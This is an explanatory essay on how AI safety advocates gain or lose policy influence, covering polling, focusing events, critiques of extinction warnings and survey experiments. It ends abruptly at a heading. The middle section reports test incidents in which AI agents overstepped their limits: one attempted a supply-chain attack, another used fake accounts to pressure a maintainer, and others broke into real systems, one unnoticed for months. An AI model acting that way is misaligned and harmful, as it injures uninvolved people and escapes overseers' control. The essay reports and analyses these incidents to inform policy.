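# Why AI safety advocates win or lose influence on policy: extinction warnings and documented harms

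## Who the advocates are and how an issue becomes law

AI safety advocates are a loose collection of researchers, campaign groups, funders and AI company employees who have pressed governments since 2023 to guard against catastrophe from advanced AI. Their gravest concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They share lawmakers' attention with groups that care more about documented harms, damage AI has already done to identifiable people, such as a death, a sexual deepfake or a wrongful job rejection. Both camps want rules, but they argue about which kind of danger persuades governments to write them.

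Public support for regulating AI seems as though it should make the advocates' work easy. University of Southern California researchers polled 2,980 Americans in October 2026, and 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Majorities of Democrats (86%), Republicans (68%) and people who use AI every day (73%) agreed. In a September poll by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping it under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a third survey, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, 2026, *Poll*).

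Yet by December 2026 Congress had passed no law limiting how capable an AI system a company may build. Britain had no general AI law either, and most binding rules in American states covered narrow subjects. The European Union, which adopted a broad AI Act in 2024, is the large exception.

### The groups that want rules

Advocates who worry about catastrophe range from policy organisations that ask for safety testing and incident reports to activists who want development to stop. The activists include the protest group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit whose president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the field's money comes from a small group of people who got rich in technology. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook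 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Many donors and staff also come out of effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI safety and effective altruism as so entangled that the public can hardly tell them apart. This association hurts advocates politically, because Silicon Valley tends to see effective altruists as heavy-handed regulators and parts of the Washington left distrust them even more.

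Researchers and civil rights groups who worry about discrimination, surveillance and labour are often called the AI ethics camp. They want audits of software that screens job applicants or benefit claims, limits on police use of facial recognition, and some influence for workers over the systems that manage them. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after leaving Google, started with money from funders including the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Labour unions fund their campaigns from members' dues. People in this camp often regard extinction warnings as a distraction from the harms they study.

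Child-safety groups want age limits, safeguards for users in crisis, and the right to sue when a chatbot harms a minor. Common Sense Media, the best-known of them in the United States, rated films and apps for parents for two decades before it turned to AI. Its money comes from donations, foundation grants and partnerships with companies. Bereaved parents, who have no funder, often influence legislators at a hearing more than any organisation does.

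Some advocates work for the companies they warn about, or used to. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. AI companies also spend money on AI policy. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI rules.

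These groups overlap. Sneha Revanur started the youth group Encode in 2020 to fight biased algorithms in California's courts, and a few years later Encode was sponsoring bills about catastrophic risk. All of the groups face a better-funded opponent, Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend without limit on elections) backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. According to Transformer, the network had reported raising over $75 million by spring 2026 and put its own total at $140 million.

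### Why popular support is not enough

Policies with broad public support often don't become law. For years, more than 80% of Americans have supported background checks for all gun buyers, but Congress has never required them. This is partly because opinion, which is what people think about an issue, differs from salience, which is how important they think it is compared with other problems.

Far more Americans want more regulation of AI than consider AI a top priority. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October survey by a progressive polling project, 66% wanted more regulation. Asked to pick five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 21% included AI, against 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Even fewer people choose AI when they can pick only one issue. Navigator Research's *Congressional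 Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts named it as the top priority in May 2026. Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a long-running series in which Americans answer in their own words, has no category for AI. The nearest one, on the advancement of computers and technology, drew 1% in autumn 2026.

The headline of EPIC's *Tech Insider* (2026), posted by a Washington privacy group before the midterm elections, gave a much higher figure, with 56% citing AI as a factor in their vote. The numbers don't really conflict, because someone can count AI among the reasons for a vote and still put rent and groceries first. Legislators can tell from the ranking which issue might lose them a seat.

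Legislators' beliefs about that ranking also matter. In April 2026 Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres.

But the share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the biggest rise Navigator Research recorded for any issue that year. Candidates noticed the change. *The AI Election* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that the count is meaningful because campaigns test their messages before they buy airtime.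 That seems right, although the group plainly wants Democrats to run on the issue. The most common advertisements also tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, so AI owed some of its new prominence to issues that were already prominent.

Low salience tends to favor industry, because a legislator who disappoints voters on an issue few of them follow risks little, while one who opposes an industry faces its lobbyists and campaign money. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found this pattern in fights over corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). Business usually got its way while the subject stayed out of the news, but lost much of that advantage once voters started to care.

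The 2026 midterms look like an early sign of the same shift in AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". These losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because Democrats won control of Congress that night and many of those Republicans might have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits voters' anger about data centres with shaping several key races. But neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI, as 51% of adults in a July survey by the Pew Research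 Center (2026) agreed with neither on AI policy.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Salience can rise slowly, as it did through 2026, or jump because of what political scientists call a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines this as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, that the public and policymakers learn about at practically the same time, and that either does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come. By this definition, an event can focus attention without hurting anybody, provided it convinces people that something worse is possible.

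A focusing event need not be an accident. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025) treats the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as one, and analyses 3.8 million tweets about it by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. The conversation grew more critical over the following two months as users who were more sceptical joined in, many of them in occupations built around writing. Most early enthusiasts had not changed their minds. An event, including a disaster, can therefore change a debate by bringing in new people, even if it persuades few of those already involved.

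To turn attention into law, advocates also need a proposal ready. Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention because seismologists and engineers had organised to ask for it, whereas hurricanes had few such advocates and led mainly to talk of relief. John Kingdon described this process more generally in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He identified three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials recognise, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which covers elections, the national mood and the balance of organised interests. A law becomes possible when the three meet, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Because the window usually closes quickly, people who want a particular law have to draft it and find sponsors beforehand,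 then attach it to whatever problem is getting attention when the window opens.

AI safety advocates disagree about whether they should want a lot of public attention for the issue. For years they worked mainly through private conversations among researchers, executives and officials, partly because they worried that publicity would start a race to build the AI they feared. Transformer notes that this worry was reasonable, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), about AI that far exceeds human ability, helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But 17 prominent AI safety experts, surveyed about the community's mistakes, complained mainly that it argued too theoretically and was too insular.

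The commentator Anton Leicht still resists the idea of a mass movement. He thinks the advocates' best assets are expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could squander both. The causes that draw crowds, such as child safety or a moratorium on data centres, could also push existential risk out of the resulting law. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that turn up will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the general public, would approach people through their worries about their children or a data centre next door, which he calls "side roads" to the same destination.

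In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic. This supports both sides of the argument, because advocates with so little popular backing need allies, but those allies would have little reason to keep existential risk in the bill when negotiations got difficult. McCoy has the stronger case on quiet politics, which favours the industry because it has the most money and access. Even MIRI has moved towards mass persuasion after decades of treating it as a distraction. In February 2026 Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, talked with Senator Bernie Sanders, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

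### A scale of influence

In April 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made large companies check their automated decision systems for bias. Newspapers covered the bill, and the sponsors introduced new versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither chamber of Congress passed any of the three. No company had to change anything as a result, so counting headlines or bills introduced would overstate the sponsors' influence on policy.

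A scale with five steps keeps such things apart.

| Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1. Attention | News coverage, hearings, speeches, campaign advertisements or the introduction of a bill |
| 2. A new institution | A government sets up and staffs a body to work on the problem, without giving it power over companies |
| 3. A transparency law | Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, but can build what they like |
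| 4. A binding limit | A law or order forbids, delays or sets conditions on something that companies build, release or sell |
| 5. Enforcement | A regulator, prosecutor or court uses a rule against somebody |

Governments can skip steps on this scale. An official with the right powers can impose a binding limit overnight, and a prosecutor can enforce a transparency law. Progress can also be undone by a veto, a court ruling or preemption, which is when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Advocates who defeat a preemption bill have kept what they had, which is a win even though the score doesn't change. A high score doesn't prove that advocates deserve the credit, because officials may have wanted the rule anyway.

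### The claim about documented harm

Many strategists believe that lawmakers respond to damage they can see. The strong version of this claim is that only documented harm moves lawmakers to act, and that warnings without real victims get nothing more than attention. The weak version is that documented harm moves them more easily, so rules about it tend to come sooner or go further up the scale.

Under the strong form, documented harm is necessary, so a clear counterexample counts heavily against it. A new institute founded on a warning alone would weaken the strong form, and a binding limit adopted before anyone had been harmed would refute it. Documented harms that produce no law don't count against it, since nobody says that harm is always sufficient. They do count against the weak form, which is about how often and how far documented harms influence policy, though no single case can settle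 it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, for example, did not become law even though researchers had already documented biased software when its sponsors introduced it.

The weak form is hard to test, partly because rules about documented harms are often cheaper for the industry. Requiring a companion chatbot (one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support) to respond properly when a teenager mentions suicide costs far less than restricting frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time. Lawmakers might pass the first kind of rule more readily because companies fought it less, even if they found both dangers equally convincing. Experiments that compare messages avoid this problem, but they measure survey answers rather than what legislatures do.

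The other difficulty is that some evidence fits neither category. A test may show that an AI system can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a secure network. Such a demonstrated capability is much more concrete than a forecast, but it has no victims. If a government imposes a binding limit because of one, the strong form fails, but the advocates who warned about extinction in general terms cannot claim that their warnings led to the limit.

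## The charge that superintelligence warnings are overstated

People who call extinction warnings overstated may mean that the warnings are false or exaggerated, distract from documented harms, help AI companies by advertising how powerful their products are, or fail to persuade governments. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", made most of these charges. It contrasted fearmongering with serious discussion of actual risks, and compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

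Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A warning can help sell products or persuade a parliament whether or not it is true.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The warnings are exaggerated | Reasons to think catastrophe is too improbable to matter, beyond the fact that it hasn't happened yet |
| They distract from documented harms | Less attention, money or legislation for those harms than they would have had without the warnings |
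| They serve AI companies | More investment or weaker rules because of the warnings, rather than because of the products |
| They fail politically | Cases in which governments heard the warnings and did nothing, or acted only after somebody got hurt |

### The argument from the record

The warnings rest on an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and repeating this process would eventually produce a superintelligence. If its goals conflicted with human interests and nobody could switch it off, humanity might not survive.

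El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared each link in this chain with what AI systems had done by November 2025, and concluded that the warnings lacked "empirical warrant". No system had kept improving itself without human direction. None had shown strategic awareness or turned out to be incurably and lethally misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend). Human researchers had devised every major design advance since 2023. Performance had risen smoothly with the computing power that companies paid for, with no sudden take-off.

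Some of this evidence is weak. El Louadi points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. But by then the leading models were close to full marks, so they had little room to improve. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time no AI could do any AI research. The absence of a misalignment catastrophe is better evidence, since by 2025 people were using capable models on a huge scale.

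The computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, the day after Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill billions of people. Newport thinks that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will work out the remaining steps by programming better versions of themselves. Newport considers this a science-fiction trope that lets the companies avoid discussing technical details. But the piece also lacks technical details, since it doesn't say which innovations are missing or why AI systems that help with research couldn't find them.

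Other sceptics accept that superintelligence may be possible but expect people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about malicious use. Others argue that a superintelligence would depend on humans for electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep humans alive until machines could run the whole economy.

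Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined these arguments premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They doubt that safeguards would work once a superintelligence exists, because a machine that outdoes people at planning and persuasion could probably get resources without their consent and talk them out of switching it off. They do not object to deciding beforehand not to build one. Pinker's advice is close to what campaigners for a pause want, so it works better as a policy than as a reason to ignore the warnings.

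The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the smaller the probability that justifies attention. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Even a one in ten million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. Those who want to dismiss the danger therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it, just as an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

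One objection to acting on tiny probabilities of disaster is called Pascal's mugging. If such probabilities count, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

But those estimates may not mean much. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that they are polled scientists' personal judgements about something unprecedented, and that putting them into formulas makes them look more precise than they are. The paper also attacks longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate today's decisions, because multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people makes it outweigh any present injustice.

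Price's argument counts only people alive today, so the attack on longtermism doesn't affect it. The objection about precision does, but it applies to confident reassurance as much as to confident alarm. Someone who thinks nobody can know the probability can't consistently claim that it is below one in ten million.

Price's principle can't show that a particular policy is justified. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives the example of requiring a government licence to train advanced AI. This would make it harder for small firms and open-source developers to compete, in order to prevent something that might never happen. Policymakers can set a low bar for taking a risk seriously and a much higher one for adopting measures like that.

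### What happened in 2026

El Louadi's record stopped in November 2025. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several of them a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched some safety filters off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* said that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5.

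In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

AISI's mistakes contributed to this. It had misconfigured the exercise so that there was no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas, Cyber Daily reported. AISI hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

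In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

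The incident counts against El Louadi's argument, which took chatbots' flattery of their users as a sign that AI defers to people too much to pursue goals coldly. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger in pursuit of its goal. But its testers had set that goal, and the attack was aimed at solving a puzzle. Nothing in the incident suggests that the model was seeking power for itself.

The incident also bears on Schmidt's confidence that humans would notice. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, but it had been going on since 25 July, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models, told they were in a simulation, broke into real systems. Anthropic took longer to discover one of these, which happened in January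 2026. A first search of 141,000 transcripts missed it, and the company didn't find it until August. A wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. Such behaviour therefore seems to have been rare, which gives the sceptics some support, but people didn't reliably notice it at the time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of frontier models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would have prevented the harm. The reviewers called the company's report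 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

The review is probably the best evidence that talk of *present* catastrophe would be exaggerated, because it comes from people whose job is to look for such dangers. It is much less reassuring about the future. If models are safe mainly because they are weak, they become less safe as they improve. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models as "very low", and by the following August Anthropic was calling it "low".

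METR had much fuller access when it studied whether AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

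Five days later, this estimate led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to bring its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

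The forecasters got the end of 2027 by extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending the trend in how much staff say AI helps them. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data about one company, some of it self-reported. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The forecasters hadn't worked out why that model was so far off, and it may be wrong again in either direction.

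The group's record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Progress was slower than they had predicted, but too fast to dismiss the scenario as fantasy. They also want a pause in frontier development, so they are not neutral.

Even so, by late 2026 El Louadi's "exactly zero instances" of self-improvement no longer fit the situation well. AI was helping to build better AI, although people had not yet handed the research over to it. This makes superintelligence more plausible and Newport's confidence that it is a fairy tale harder to defend, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is. To cause extinction, a superintelligence would also need goals that conflict with human survival, the means to kill everyone and the ability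 to stop people from intervening. The AISI incident is relevant to the first condition because it is evidence that models can disregard limits that any decent person would recognise. Whether anything could meet the other two is still mostly a matter of argument.

### Distraction from documented harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to documented harms. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made this case in *AI Causes Real Harm* (2023), an essay for *Scientific American*. They listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as dangers of tools already on the market, and argued that talk of the end of humanity draws regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

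O'Shaughnessy gave examples of how this might happen. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary safety commitments with leading AI developers, but these applied only to models more powerful than any then in use, which largely exempted products that companies were already bringing to market. The same year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing scheme to Congress that he said was "not for what these models are capable of today". In O'Shaughnessy's account, Altman brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

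O'Shaughnessy's most persuasive point is that if superintelligence is treated as a national security matter, decisions move to places like the G7 and the National Security Council, which leave out the civil society groups that know most about AI's effects on civil rights. The public may be able to worry about extinction and documented harms at once, but only a limited number of people can take part in these meetings.

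In reply, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction warnings happens, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Interest in AI ethics also grew or held steady, judging by Google searches and funding for organisations in the field. They find little support for the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms, but concede that there could be some distraction. Removing bias from training data, for example, might help people now and do nothing about superintelligence, so somebody has to decide how much effort to put into it.

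Search trends can't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But it is up to the critics to support their claim, and they haven't identified a law on documented harms that failed because of extinction warnings. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the hypothesis on survey respondents and found no sign that reading about existential risk made people worry less about present harms.

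The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the two camps have separated their subjects in the wrong place. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. A regulator who addresses these smaller harms may therefore also reduce existential risk.

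Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy and weakened democracies can't coordinate against existential threats. They find this path about as plausible as misaligned AI, and complain that longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model.

This gives the two camps a reason to support some of the same laws. Their priorities still differ, because stopping deepfakes would do little against a superintelligence that arrived in a few years. It is also unclear how often accumulated harms would lead to permanent collapse rather than a bad period from which societies recover.

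### Free advertising for AI companies

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient danger for a business to worry about, because the worry costs nothing in the near term. Profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule against emotionally manipulative chatbots, by contrast, could cost the business money this year.

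The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, makes a better version of the argument, one that doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Marcus thinks that people who sincerely wanted to slow AI down kept announcing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was nearly here, which gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this belief may partly explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. OpenAI then signed a contract instead. Bostrom's warnings had earlier drawn people into the AI race by helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

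Marcus thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, since even ten or twenty years isn't a lot of time. But he also believes the warnings were premature, and some of his reasons are now out of date. In the summer of 2025 he struggled to find any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, AISI found agents doing so when it didn't want them to. The argument that the warnings backfire still holds, and may even be stronger. Telling a defence ministry that a technology will decide the fate of the world is likely to make it want the technology, especially if the claim is true.

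It is harder to show that the warnings caused the boom. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. According to a whistleblower complaint, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would make little sense if it wanted those risks widely known.

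Newport now doubts the cynical explanation, after talking to people connected to the companies. He thinks that they really believe in superintelligence and that this makes them reckless. His example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. He thinks OpenAI had removed restrictions and contained the agents poorly because it was desperate to reach a milestone on the way to superintelligence. If so, a mistaken belief in superintelligence could do a lot of damage, but most of the blame would belong to the people racing to build it.

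Companies have probably gained from the warnings at times, but nobody has separated that gain from what they gained because hundreds of millions of people chose to use their products. A company's motive for repeating a warning also does not affect whether the warning is true.

### Political failure

Marcus quotes the commentator Casey Mock, who argues that the warnings fail politically because the people who give them treat politicians as game pieces that will respond sensibly to a careful argument. Real governments also act out of impulse, ideology and petty rivalry, so a warning meant to produce caution may produce greed instead.

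This charge is in some tension with the distraction hypothesis, because warnings that can't persuade politicians are unlikely to have crowded out much else. Both claims could be true only if extinction warnings led to hearings, speeches and summits, and used up officials' time, without producing rules. Swoboda and colleagues cite Newsom's veto to show that concern about catastrophic risk hadn't taken over lawmaking, but an advocate of the vetoed bill would count the veto as a defeat.

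By 2026, demonstrated AI capabilities had complicated the charge that superintelligence warnings are overstated. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, discussed the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry, and said policymakers needed factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. A hearing is only attention, the lowest step on the scale of influence. But senators were now discussing AI agents that escape human control, and they had taken up the subject because of incidents rather than forecasts of extinction.

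## Experiments on extinction warnings and concrete messages

The effect of a message is hard to judge from political events, because a warning, a scandal and an election can all happen in the same month. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving people different messages at random, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the messages. These experiments suggest that extinction warnings don't make people care less about documented harms. They also suggest that the warnings do little to make people want to act, although this evidence is weaker and some of it comes from organisations that campaign on AI.

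### Extinction headlines and other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people in three experiments. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024 (Study 1), 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May (Study 2), and 4,800 Americans in June (Study 3). Nobody took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data so that they couldn't tailor them to the results.

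Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines and their opening lines on one topic, either AI as an existential threat, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that no group got livelier prose than another.

Participants then rated how worrying or promising AI was. In Study 1, the question was about *capability*, meaning how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (whether an outcome would occur within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it did). They used all three measures in Study 3.

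The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, though a ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of *immediate* risks should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the headlines' effect on those ratings, in points.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect (β) | Adjusted P |
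|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The three studies tested 69 hypotheses in total, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 three or four would pass by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P values upwards to allow for this.

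Only one of the seven effects is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower out of ten. The evidence for this fall was strong before the adjustment and narrowly missed the significance threshold after it, though a P value of 0.051 is still some evidence. But Study 3 had more participants and found a small effect in the opposite direction, +0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That figure and its unadjusted P value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. However, half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so extinction warnings could still distract people in Britain somewhat from immediate risks.

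Only one effect clearly passed the threshold, and it was the opposite of distraction. In Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes other bad news about it seem more believable. This effect, too, shrank in Study 3.

People in Study 3 considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe would affect the whole species. This suggests that the impact question measured how seriously people took a subject more than how much damage they expected.

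Participants also rated the two kinds of danger without having to choose between them, whereas a busy legislature must choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, gets the implications about right. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Critics such as O'Shaughnessy were mostly worried about institutions.

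### Making people choose

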